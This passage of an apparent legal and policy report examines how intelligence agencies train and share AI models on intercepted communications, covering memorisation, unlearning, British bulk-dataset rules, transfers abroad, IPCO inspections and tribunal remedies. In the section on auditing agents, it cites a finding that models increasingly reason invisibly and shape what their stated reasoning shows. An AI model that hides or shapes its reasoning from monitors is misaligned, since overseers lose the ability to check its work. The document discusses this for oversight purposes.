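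A private email that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be reproduced in full than a famous book. But intercepted email repeats a lot of text. A signature with a phone number may appear in hundreds of messages, and each reply may quote the whole conversation before it. If the sender in Manchester and the friend in Karachi exchange 40 replies under a message about a hospital appointment, the training data may contain that message 40 times. An analyst who later types its opening words into the model might get the rest, even though the agency has deleted every copy.

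A model can also reveal information from its training data without repeating a sentence of it, for instance by answering a question about who was ill. The risk depends on the kind of model. One that only scores messages cannot reproduce their text, but unusually confident scores may still show which messages it was trained on.

A passage that the model can reproduce should count as a copy under the British rule, even if no engineer can find where the model stores it. The Court's rulings on coded data such as DNA profiles support this. General knowledge of how smugglers write should not count as a copy. Facts about a named person that the model can state in new words are harder to classify, but the effect on that person is much the same as keeping a summary.

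### Removing what a model has learned

The surest way to remove the influence of deleted data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Engineers can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. To delete one message, they then retrain only the model that was trained on it. This would suit a company that gets occasional deletion requests, but it is little help to an interception agency if all its messages expire within a few months, because all 20 models would soon need retraining.

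Other methods, known as unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it performs badly on the data in question. They take much less computing, but they may hide a passage without removing it. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can bring back material that seemed to be gone. A filter can block particular passages from the model's answers, but it doesn't remove them from the model, and it may need a list of the passages the agency was supposed to delete.

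Engineers can also limit memorisation with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single message affects the model much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including a message multiplies the probability of any given result by at most *e*^ε, where engineers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the model will behave almost as if the message had been left out. But for someone who sent 30 of the messages, the factor could be as high as *e*^3, or about 20. An agency should therefore apply the guarantee to each person rather than each message, which requires more noise and makes the model less accurate.

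An agency can test a removal method by planting made-up sentences in the training data. Suppose it plants 1,000, each containing a random code, and the finished model can complete 40 of them. After unlearning, the model completes none, but after brief training on unrelated text it completes 25 again. The unlearning had therefore hidden most of the 40 rather than removed them. Even if none had come back, a test of this size could not rule out a true rate of about 0.3 per cent. If real messages behaved like the planted ones, that rate would leave 150,000 out of 50 million recoverable.

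British law defines destruction as deleting data so that access to them becomes impossible. *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), a code of practice for the intelligence agencies, adds that they need not physically destroy hardware. Its passage on destruction covers copies, extracts and summaries but does not mention models trained on the data. If a prompt can still make a model reproduce an intercepted message, access is possible and the agency has not destroyed the message. It is less clear what the definition requires when testers have tried to extract a message and failed, because a better tester might succeed.

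A practical answer is to give a model the same expiry date as the data used to train it. An agency that already retrains its models every few months would lose little. For a large language model, engineers can leave the purchased model unchanged and store what it learns from intercepted messages in a small separate file, which the agency can delete when the data expires.

### Britain's lighter rules for training data

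British legislators have mostly discussed AI training in connection with bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a warrant, approved by a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, to keep and examine such a dataset, even if anyone could download it.

The agencies wanted lighter rules for the least private datasets. Lord Anderson, a barrister, assessed their case for the Government in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). In 2021, the Court had relied on his earlier review of bulk powers.

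He described two examples of agencies using data to train models. GCHQ had used bulk personal datasets to build a model that searches by meaning, and then used the model to search "other warranted data" in English and a foreign language at once. MI5 analysts label images so that a model can learn to recognise firearms. The warranted data that GCHQ searched could well have included intercepted messages, though the review does not specify. If so, rules on bulk personal datasets affect how an agency searches intercepted material, even when the model was trained on other data.

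The agencies' main complaint was delay. At MI5, getting a new warrant for a dataset took a median of more than three months. Staff first had to check the dataset for sensitive information, often by hand, which is unworkable for text from billions of web pages. Engineers training a model need to try one dataset after another. The agencies' commercial partners could use the same public data freely. According to Anderson, the wait for permission to use standard training data baffled and frustrated talented data scientists, whom the agencies find hard to recruit.

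Privacy International and the civil liberties group Liberty opposed any weakening of the rules. Both thought the existing safeguards were already inadequate, and Privacy International denied that changes in technology since 2016 had stopped the safeguards from working.

Anderson found the operational case compelling and backed a separate regime for data in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news articles and company registers. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20 per cent of their datasets fell into this category, and GCHQ about 8 per cent. The agencies originally proposed to approve these datasets themselves. Anderson insisted on approval by a Judicial Commissioner, because an agency will always have an interest in classifying a dataset as less private.

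The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created the new regime, which came into force that October. The head of an agency, or an official acting for the head, authorises each dataset for 12 months. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision in advance unless it is urgent or the dataset belongs to a category that a Commissioner has already approved. The Commissioner reviews only whether the data meet the privacy test.

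This arrangement is reasonable for data that really are public, since it makes little sense to spend months seeking permission for a training set that anyone can download.

Anderson had wondered whether an agency's planned use of a dataset should affect the privacy test, but left the question open because the agencies had not developed an argument about it. Under the new code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets*, planned use can affect the test. Data that would not normally qualify for the lighter regime may do so if the agency will use them only to develop capabilities, for example by training models.

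The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies, saw this passage in draft. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) agrees that the use of data is relevant, but says that training does not necessarily point to a low expectation of privacy and, depending on what the model is for, "might actually suggest the contrary".

IPCO has the better argument, although the agencies can fairly reply that engineers use the structure of a whole dataset and do not look anyone up. People who describe their depression on a members-only forum do not expect less privacy just because the reader is an engineer training a model. They have more reason to object if the model is meant to recognise depressed people.

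Under the code, an agency that gets approval for a category of datasets for research and development cannot use them for anything else without separate authorisation. But this restricts only the datasets and not the finished model, which the agency presumably built to use in operations.

When an agency finds sensitive information in a dataset it had classified as low in privacy, it must stop using that information, remove it from the dataset, and either delete it or seek an ordinary warrant. The code leaves a similar gap here because it does not explain what should happen to a model already trained on that information. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the draft codes more generally for failing to limit the regime's "ambiguity and potential for arbitrariness".

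Intercepted data normally stay under the interception rules rather than the dataset regimes. But a minister can move an intercepted dataset, such as a public list of companies attached to an intercepted email, into the lighter regime if a Judicial Commissioner approves. The minister can keep some of the interception rules in force, and must keep the bans on using intercepted material in court or disclosing it without authority.

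Private emails should fail the privacy test, so this route should be narrow. The code's passage on training makes it too wide, and a Commissioner who shares IPCO's doubts may be the main obstacle for an agency trying to use it.

### Sending intercepted material abroad

The European Court of Human Rights set its first specific rules for sharing intercepted material with other countries in paragraph 362 of *Big Brother Watch*. A state may send foreign states or international organisations only material that it has collected and stored in line with the Convention. Four further conditions apply to the transfer itself:

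1. National law must clearly set out when a transfer may take place.
2. The sending state must ensure that the recipient has safeguards capable of preventing abuse and disproportionate interference. In particular, the recipient must store the material securely and restrict its onward disclosure.
3. Stronger safeguards must apply when it is clear that the material needs special confidentiality, as a journalist's does.
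4. Transfers to foreign intelligence partners must be subject to independent control.

The second condition is fairly weak because the recipient does not have to protect the material as well as the sender does, and the sender does not have to obtain an assurance before every transfer. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque contrasted this with the EU Court of Justice, which limits exchanges with foreign intelligence services that do not offer "essentially equivalent" protection.

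Britain met the Court's requirements, unlike Sweden, whose law did not oblige its agency to consider privacy before a transfer. British agencies had to take reasonable steps to ensure that a partner would keep the material safe, copy it as little as possible, and return or destroy it once it was no longer needed. The partner could not pass it to a third country without the supplying agency's agreement.

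Partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could also access parts of GCHQ's intercepted material on their own systems. Their analysts first had to complete the same legal training as GCHQ's staff. The Court gave particular weight to oversight by the British Commissioner, whose inspectors met the partners' representatives and watched a demonstration of how they requested access.

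### Material received from abroad

The Court found by twelve votes to five that there was no violation in the reverse case, in which Britain asks a partner such as the NSA for messages.

The majority held that Britain was not responsible for the American interception, because it did not control the NSA. The interference with privacy began when Britain asked for the material and continued when it received, stored and used it. The law must therefore set clear rules for requests, so that an agency cannot use a partner to get round its own country's law. Once the material arrives, the usual safeguards on examination, storage, sharing and destruction apply, along with independent supervision and the possibility of later review. But the majority did not require an independent body to approve the request.

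Under the British rules, an agency could normally make a request only if it had a warrant covering the target's communications. In exceptional cases a minister could personally approve a request without one, but the Government said this had never happened.

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak dissented. They saw no reason for protection to depend on whether the authorities intercepted a message themselves or asked someone else for it. They considered the minister who approved the warrants no more independent here than in British bulk interception, where the Court had just found ministerial approval inadequate. They also thought that a rule against circumventing the law was not enough by itself, because someone has to make sure that officials obey it.

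Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, the fifth dissenter, gave the example of a message on a cable from Britain to the United States. GCHQ needs independent approval to copy the message at the British end, but not to receive a copy that the NSA made at the American end.

The dissenters are more persuasive. The majority could fairly say that a request for a known person's messages is much narrower than bulk interception, but its narrowness makes independent approval easier to arrange. The gap is smaller in Britain now, because a judge must approve the warrants that such requests normally depend on.

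Another gap concerns the intelligence GCHQ receives from foreign partners, which IPCO reports may contain legally privileged or other confidential information. If GCHQ had obtained this material under its own warrant, it would have had to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek approval, but no law requires this when the material comes from a partner. GCHQ voluntarily refers such material to a Commissioner, and the Commissioner has asked the Government to make this a legal duty.

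### A shared model, its outputs and a private supplier

The Court wrote about sending and receiving messages and data about those messages. AI gives agencies new ways to share what they have intercepted, and the judgment covers some of these ways much better than others.

| Case | What the text of the judgment covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agency gives a partner a model trained on intercepted messages | Messages the partner can extract from the model, on a natural reading | Whether the model itself is intercepted "material" |
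| An agency sends a partner the model's outputs | Translations and extracts, and very probably summaries | Scores, labels and predictions about people |
| A company processes intercepted messages for the agency | The general duty to take precautions when passing material to "other parties" | Whether anything like the four transfer conditions applies |

A shared model is the hardest to control. An agency that sends a partner 200 messages knows what it has sent and can ask for them back. If it sends a model trained on 50 million messages, it cannot list what the partner might extract, and the partner can copy the model or train it further. The agency would find it difficult to promise stronger protection for journalists' messages without knowing which ones the model can reproduce.

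An agency could avoid much of this by keeping the model on its own computers and letting the partner send questions. It could then log each question and withdraw access. The Court noted that some states already let partners use their systems directly, so paragraph 362 suits this arrangement better. If the agency hands the model over, a team that did not build it should first try to extract messages from it, and the agency should treat the model as intercepted material unless the team can extract almost none.

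The same problem arises when an agency receives a model rather than shares one. The Court wanted the safeguards for received messages to cover anything from a foreign service that "could be the product of intercept". A model from the NSA could easily fit that description, but GCHQ might not know what data the NSA had trained it on, so GCHQ should ask before using it.

Safeguards are easier to apply to AI outputs that repeat or condense a message. The old British rules treated extracts and summaries much like the original, and an agency could hardly avoid the transfer conditions by translating an email before sending it. The safeguards should also cover a label such as "probable courier, 0.93", even if an agency argues that the label is its own analysis because it contains none of the sender's words. A foreign police force could arrest someone because of the label while knowing less about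 its reliability than if officers had read the message.

The third condition, which applies when it is "clear" that material is confidential, may also fail to cover some outputs. A summary may not mention that its information came from a reporter's source. The agency should therefore attach a confidentiality marking to the original message and have its software copy the marking to every summary and label derived from that message.

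Private suppliers fall outside the wording of paragraph 362, which concerns foreign states and international organisations. But the fifth of the Court's eight criteria does apply to them, because it covers sharing material with other parties. The British rules that the Court approved under that criterion would give real protection, because they allowed disclosure only to vetted people who needed the material for an authorised purpose, limited the number of copies, and applied both inside and outside the agency.

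How far those rules apply depends on what the company can see. If an agency buys a model and runs it on its own computers, it discloses nothing to the company. If the data are in the company's data centre but only the agency can decrypt them, the company can't read what it stores, though processing usually requires decrypting the data at some point. If the agency sends messages to a model that the company runs, the company's systems may hold readable text in memory, error reports and logs. Its staff may look at some of that text to investigate a fault or suspected misuse.

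Anderson found that British agencies increasingly use commercial computing platforms, where they can share data with universities or start-ups. His finding was not specific to intercepted messages. But the agencies complained that commercial systems did not meet the storage rules for bulk datasets, which shows how strong the pressure to relax such rules can be.

If an agency uses a foreign supplier, a government with jurisdiction over that company may be able to order it to hand over the agency's data. Intercepted messages could then reach another state without the agency deciding to share them, which is a risk the transfer conditions were meant to control. The agency should assess this risk as it would a direct transfer, and should prefer an arrangement in which the company cannot read the data.

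The agency needs to set its own limits on the model's supplier, even if the supplier already limits how customers use the model. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on intercepted messages, set a short deletion period for logs and backups, and let the agency's oversight body inspect the systems. If the supplier has already trained on the messages, deleting the agency's files will not be enough, and the agency may have no way to test the supplier's model.

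## Supervision, later review and remedies

If an agency promises to delete messages on time, log its AI agents' searches and test its models, someone outside the agency has to find out whether it does. The 2021 test relies on three checks for this: supervision during interception, independent review afterwards, and a remedy for people who suspect that an agency has intercepted their messages.

### What the three checks require

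In paragraph 356 of *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights required supervision of every stage: the first authorisation and any renewals, the choice of bearers and selectors, and the use, storage, sharing and deletion of the material. The supervisor must be able to judge whether each step is necessary and proportionate, given how far it intrudes on people's rights. The agency must keep detailed records at every stage to make this possible.

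The Court wrote less about later review, and did not specify how often the reviewing body must look or how much it must examine.

The Court was more specific about remedies, in paragraphs 357 to 359. Anyone who suspects interception must be able to challenge either the interception or the whole regime. The state need not notify people afterwards, as long as they can complain without a notice. The Court thought this could protect people better than a duty to notify, because secrecy exceptions may leave such a duty with little effect, and an agency may not know where a foreign target lives. Swedish law required the signals agency to notify some of the people it had singled out, but because of secrecy it had never notified anyone by the time of the Court's judgment.

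The body that hears complaints must be independent of the executive, but it need not be a court. Its procedure must be fair and, as far as possible, let both sides argue their case. The body must give reasons and make binding decisions, including orders to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material.

These checks catch different faults. A supervisor can stop a bad search while it is running, and a later reviewer can discover that a model which looked useful in March had produced nothing by December. A complainant may know something that neither could find in the records, such as that the phone number an agency attributes to a smuggler has been hers since last spring.

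Sweden's experience shows why the later reviewer has to be separate from those who run the system. Its Inspectorate could order the signals agency to stop collecting or to destroy material that fell outside a permit, but it also helped to run the system it was reviewing. The 2024 reform made later review independent. The best evidence that it works would be figures on how many complaints the reviewer upholds and how often it orders the agency to change something.

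### Inspections and errors in Britain

IPCO, the British Commissioner's office, oversees about 600 public authorities, from GCHQ to local councils. Its annual report for 2024 records 393 inspections, 36 of them at the three intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. IPCO spent £15.3 million in 2024/25, including £11 million on pay. The three agencies' combined budget that year was £4.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*.

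IPCO's Judicial Commissioners approve warrants and also help with inspections. In October 2024 IPCO reduced their number from 15 to 13, and the time each one works from 90 days a year to 80. That cut the total from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO expected no effect on authorisations, but it warned that further cuts to its funding could make inspections less frequent or less thorough, just as public authorities were using more AI.

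One organisation therefore approves bulk warrants and inspects what the agencies do with them. A commissioner who approved a warrant may find it awkward to conclude later that the interception was disproportionate. This overlap matters less than Sweden's did, because a separate body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints.

The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. GCHQ's errors in bulk interception and bulk hacking rose from 38 to 75. IPCO attributed that rise to better reporting and more internal reviews, and found no sign that GCHQ had intruded on people more. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 after it began to audit its staff's recorded reasons more strictly, and most of these errors were typing mistakes. The totals depend heavily on how thoroughly people check for errors, so a low total can mean that errors are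 being missed.

The error figures would also be a poor guide to an AI system's accuracy, because they generally count the times an authority broke a rule, not the times it reached a wrong conclusion. A model could flag thousands of innocent people's messages under a valid warrant without adding to the error count. IPCO would need to ask for a separate count of wrong flags.

The Commissioner must tell people about an error if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. No error in 2024 met this standard. In one case involving communications data from a telecoms company, police investigating child grooming questioned the occupants of an unconnected home because someone had relied on a truncated internet address. The Commissioner decided the effect on them was not serious enough. Under this standard, a person with a false label in an intelligence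 database will probably never hear about it.

IPCO also found that the agencies list the full range of operational purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. They have never applied to modify one. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test but has been discussing with the Government whether those for bulk interception should be more specific. An inspector can rarely conclude that a search fell outside a warrant if the warrant covers nearly everything the agency does.

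### When an agency misleads its overseers

In November 2023, IPCO's inspectors learned of Foreign Office documents cited in applications for certain overseas operations. They asked to see them, and in July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused. No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. The Commissioner then made a formal demand under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary handed the documents over in September, ten months after the inspectors had learned of them.

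Inspectors can also be misled, as they were in the case of Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi who was an MI5 informant. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reported that an early IPCO draft had contradicted evidence MI5 gave in court. After MI5 supplied false information, IPCO rewrote the draft, and the new version no longer contradicted that evidence.

The High Court concluded in July 2025 that MI5 had misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the Commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers (ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament, *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*, 2025). A year later, the Deputy Commissioner's investigation found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). The Home Secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen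 oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026).

In this case, the supervisor and the tribunal both failed because both had believed MI5, and it took a BBC journalist to expose the false evidence. The case was not about interception, but it should worry anyone who relies on several independent checks.

In an earlier failure, closer to interception, MI5 knew by 2016 of serious problems with how it stored data obtained under warrants, but did not alert the Home Secretary or its overseers. Once inspectors found out, they spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections in 2019, according to Computer Weekly. Working out how an agency's AI models behave could easily take as long.

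IPCO gets technical help from its Technology Advisory Panel, whose six members are each contracted for 20 days a year, or 120 days in total. Three are academics, and at least two of the others used to work at GCHQ. The panel can legally require agencies to hand over documents but has never done so. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says the arrangement works well because it is based on trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International replies that trust is not enough without verification.

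The panel can run its own tests and still have good relations with an agency. Trust is useful because engineers are more likely to mention a problem to someone they do not fear. With AI models, testing is also one of the few ways to find a fault that the agency has not noticed.

### New Zealand's review of AI in two agencies

The fullest public account of an overseer examining intelligence agencies' AI comes from New Zealand, which is not a party to the Convention. Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, reviewed the current and planned use of AI by the country's security service, NZSIS, and its signals intelligence agency, GCSB.

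In August 2024 Horsley published a study of AI regulation, likely uses of AI in intelligence, and the difficulties of oversight. He then wrote a classified report on which AI systems the two agencies have and how they assess, approve, deploy and govern them. He examined policies, procedures and internal compliance checks. In June 2026 he published a short summary that leaves out technical capabilities and operations.

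New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not mention AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with the system. An agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data. If it uses AI to help with covert surveillance in a private place, it needs a warrant, which authorises the intrusion but not the AI. British law has much the same gap.

Horsley found that the agencies had approached AI cautiously. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or unstructured collections for people to analyse. Staff seemed to him to understand that a human needed to verify what the machine produced. The agencies have not signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which commits public bodies to be open about their algorithms and to provide a way to challenge decisions. But he thought their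 policies reasonably matched its principles as far as secrecy allowed.

He also found that guidance on AI was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that some documents described the risks poorly. To fill some of these gaps, the agencies had already set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists to write a framework for AI risks, keep a central list of systems, and report to senior managers and to Horsley's office.

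The public summary has no formal list of recommendations, but it contains advice. Each tool should have one authoritative, current and easily found source of information. The specialist group should work out which uses might approach or exceed the level of risk the agencies accept. The agencies should build in procedures for independent oversight while they are still adopting the technology. Horsley called this "critical" and had begun discussing with them how it would work.

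These findings are useful evidence that an overseer can gain access to an agency's AI programme early, examine its rules and get some of them improved. They are weaker evidence that the systems work properly, because the summary gives no error rates and does not mention any test of a model, though the classified report may contain both.

The finding that AI made no decisions also depends on what counts as a decision. When a model ranks more messages than analysts can open, its ranking is in practice a decision about which ones nobody will read.

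Organisations can be sincerely wrong about whether their staff or their software makes the decisions. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published a study of more than 30 employers. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security*, many believed that their AI hiring tools supported human decisions when the tools were deciding alone. An intelligence analyst may be more careful than a busy recruiter, but an inspector should still measure how often staff overrule the software before accepting that staff make the decisions.

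### What British inspectors ask about AI

IPCO began to include AI in its inspections at about the same time. In a notice, IPCO (2025) says it mainly wants to know whether AI lets authorities investigate more people, and how AI changes the intrusion on targets and bystanders. It is interested in tools that help staff write applications, collect material, analyse it, or manage its storage and deletion, and in AI features inside ordinary office software, which an agency might overlook when listing its systems.

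The annual report on 2024 describes these plans but gives no findings about any AI system. It also mentions that IPCO was considering AI tools for its own work, with people still making the decisions.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, goes into more detail. It lists questions for four stages: the idea for a model, its development, its operation, and the use of its results. It builds on the checklist that Calder wrote with Janjeva and Oswald. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and the panel says the questions have no right or wrong answers.

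Several of the questions would be hard for an agency to avoid answering. They include why ordinary written rules would not be enough, who may change the model's settings and when, and whether the model is producing results too fast for people to check. Another is whether one model's output is used directly to train a second model, with no person in between. If so, an early mistake can spread to systems that nobody thought to inspect.

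The panel also asks whether more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion once the system is in use. A model trained on real messages may flag fewer innocent people, but the people whose messages the agency uses for training may not be the ones who benefit.

### What an inspector needs to audit a model

The inspector has to be able to check the answers to such questions. She first needs to know which model the agency is running. Engineers can calculate a short code from a model's files, and the code changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. If the permit contains the code for the approved version, she can check in minutes whether the agency's model matches it. She also needs a record of the cut-off score and other settings, which the code may not cover. If an outside company runs the model, the agency may know only a version name, so its contract should require the company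 to provide the code and the record of settings.

The code shows what the agency is running on the day of the visit. To find out what it ran last month, the inspector could use a sealed sample. Suppose 100 million messages cross the tapped bearers in a day, and the system keeps one in 100,000 of those it did not flag, with their scores, where only she can open them. She gets about 1,000 messages and runs the approved model on them. The new scores should match the old ones, except for tiny rounding differences. If 40 are clearly different, the agency needs to explain why. Nobody has to read the messages, but the system has to keep some it would otherwise delete, so it should delete the sample after a month or so.

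Query logs matter most for AI agents. A useful log contains every search, every message the agent opened, the order of events, and the person who set the task. The agency's staff should not be able to edit it. Keeping such a log may be difficult when an agent searches someone else's database. IPCO has warned that auditing the agencies' access to outside datasets may be technically impossible in many cases, or unwise because the searches would leave a trail revealing whom the agency is interested in. The agency can still log the searches on its own side.

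The agent may also write down why it made each search, but this text is not a reliable record of how it reached a result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

The inspector also needs her own test messages, because the agency's may include examples the model's engineers used to improve it. Her collection should include harmless messages that resemble suspicious ones, such as a reporter's notes on a bombing, and she should keep it secret from the people who build the model.

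An inspector who wants to compare error rates between groups has to plan her sample. Suppose a model flags 8,000 messages in a month, 7,200 in English and 800 in Urdu. If she checks 100 at random, only about ten will be in Urdu, too few to conclude much. If she instead checks 100 in each language and finds that 60 of the English flags and 40 of the Urdu flags were correct, the true gap is probably between 6 and 34 percentage points. She can be fairly confident that the model's flags are less accurate for Urdu messages, but she can't say precisely how much less.

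She also needs an Urdu reader who did not work on the original cases. Analysts who have already decided that a message matters may be slow to change their minds, so their confirmations are not an independent measure.

Inspectors can do all this much more easily with direct access to the systems, which the French commission has. When an agency gives a demonstration, its staff choose the example. With direct access, an inspector can pick a day at random, follow one message from the bearer to the report, and try a search that ought to fail. Inspectors could also look up anyone they like, so the system should log their searches too, and someone outside the inspection team should check those searches.

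### Complaining without knowing

An inspector can find a fault in a model without knowing whom it has affected, while a person who complains suspects something but usually has no evidence. In Britain, that person can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal free of charge. The Tribunal can examine secret material, award compensation, and order an agency to destroy what it holds. It must now also consider complaints from people outside the country whom British agencies may have watched, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*.

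The Tribunal received over 400 cases in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2017, and dismissed most as frivolous or vexatious. These dismissals are hard to interpret, because secret surveillance attracts complaints from people who are mistaken or unwell, but someone an agency really has watched may have no better evidence than they do. The Tribunal's predecessor for interception complaints, which Parliament created in 1985, never upheld one.

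A complainant who loses does not learn whether they were under surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that "no determination" means either that no agency did anything to the complainant within the Tribunal's remit, or that an agency did something lawful. The ambiguity stops criminals and spies from using complaints to find out whether anyone is watching them.

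It is hard to reconcile with the Court's demand for reasoned decisions, the absence of which counted against Sweden. One difference is that the British Tribunal also publishes rulings on points of law, so the public can learn what the agencies may do. Those rulings are valuable, but a complainant cannot learn from them whether a model's assessment of her was wrong.

The Tribunal can make a secret hearing less one-sided. In the case that followed the Snowden disclosures, it appointed a lawyer, Counsel to the Tribunal, for the closed session. Counsel identified documents the Government ought to disclose and made sure the Tribunal heard the arguments the claimants would have wanted to make. Afterwards the Government disclosed some of its internal rules.

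But the Tribunal still depends on agencies to produce evidence, and it has limited power to punish those that don't. Computer Weekly's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal has no power to award costs against PSNI* reports that the Police Service of Northern Ireland repeatedly withheld or delayed evidence in a case about spying on two journalists, sometimes until the night before a hearing. The Tribunal could not make the force pay the journalists' legal costs. Both problems would be worse in a dispute about an AI model, where experts are expensive and the agency holds all the data.

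### Testing a decision that rests on a score

Suppose a charity worker in Leeds writes to colleagues in Urdu about relief shipments. A model meant to detect trade in weapons parts scores one of her emails 0.93. An analyst then reads three months of her messages, and she later complains.

The Tribunal must first find out that this happened. A search for her name may return nothing, because the model's records contain only message numbers and scores. The agency would have to look up her email addresses, find the numbers of her messages, and search the logs for those numbers. If it has deleted the messages but kept the labels, it may be unable to connect the labels with her unless it also recorded which message each label came from.

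The Tribunal should then ask what 0.93 means. The model uses the score only to rank messages, so it should not be read as a 93 per cent probability. If analysts have found that one in 20 messages scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 matters, her score meant about a 5 per cent chance. That might justify opening one email, but it would hardly justify opening three months of them.

The Tribunal's expert can then investigate the reason for the score. The model cannot give evidence like a witness, but the expert can experiment on it, which provides better evidence than an explanation the model writes for itself. For example, the expert could take 200 harmless Urdu messages about shipping, have a translator put them into English, and run both versions through the model. If the model flags 24 of the Urdu versions and only four of the English ones, the language is probably raising the scores. The translator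 may have changed some meanings, so the expert should read the messages that produced different results.

The charity worker should not have to prove the bias herself. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the police lost in 2020 partly because they had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal held that they still had a duty to check, even though the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological tests that the prison service used to assess his risk. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken its duty to keep accurate information, because it had known for years of concerns about using the tests on Indigenous prisoners and had not investigated them.

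Neither case involved an intelligence agency, but the same approach would suit a secret tribunal well. The tribunal could ask whether the agency had tested the model on messages like hers, and rule against the agency if it had not. It would not have to work out exactly how the model reached 0.93.

The Tribunal must also look at what the analyst did. If she read the first email, saw that it was about blankets, and continued because of the score, she became responsible for the model's mistake. If the email mentioned a detonator, she had her own reason to continue, and a fault in the model would matter less.

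It is harder to settle how much the charity worker can learn from all this. An agency could reasonably object to revealing which words raise a score, because smugglers would stop using them. It has a weaker case for hiding that a model made more mistakes in one language. The Tribunal could publish that finding without naming the charity worker, the bearer or the operation.

If she wins, the Tribunal should order the agency to destroy the messages and the score, and to correct any report that relied on them. But a fault of this kind will have affected other people who write in Urdu, and they do not know they have anything to complain about. The Tribunal can require the Commissioner's help with a case, so it could ask IPCO's inspectors to find out how many others the model wrongly flagged.

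## Other rules on AI in surveillance, and cases the test does not reach

The charity worker in Leeds would have to base her case on surveillance law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Europe has newer laws specifically for AI, but they largely exclude intelligence agencies.

### What the AI laws exclude

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Article 2(3) says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" that does the work for the state. It also exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and systems not sold or deployed in the EU if their output is used there only for those purposes. A private company that runs a model solely for an intelligence agency therefore gets the same exemption as the agency.

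The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a system built for national security comes under the Act if someone later uses it for law enforcement. If Sweden's signals agency lent a model to the police, the police would have to follow the Act. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the agency keeps the model and sends the police only a list of names.

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty on AI and human rights has a different exclusion. Under article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, without that condition.

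Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls article 3(2) a blanket exemption. While states were still negotiating the treaty, ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, argued against blanket exceptions. It pointed out that human rights treaties let states restrict rights for national security only by law and only as far as necessary and proportionate.

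The exemption can fairly be called "blanket" for the treaty's own duties, such as transparency and accountability, because a state can decline to apply any of them to its intelligence agencies. But the state must still meet its existing human rights obligations, which for bulk interception in Europe are mainly Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the 2021 test.

The AI treaty also needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but only one ratification, by the EU in May.

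Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, covers national security. It gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone considers their views, and the right to learn the reasoning behind processing whose results affect them. States may make exceptions to these rights for national security only if the exceptions are set out in law, are necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of fundamental rights. Article 11 also requires independent and effective review of national security processing.

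Convention 108+ does not list article 10 among the provisions that allow exceptions. That article requires whoever is responsible for processing data to examine the likely effect on people's rights before the processing starts. An agency would therefore have to assess a model before using it, even if it never disclosed the result. But the convention needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and it was still short of that number in 2025.

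For now, the European Convention on Human Rights therefore remains the main protection for people whose messages an intelligence agency has analysed. It requires the government to justify the interference, and a person who loses in the national courts can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. Neither AI law offers these people both safeguards.

### Limits in the German constitution

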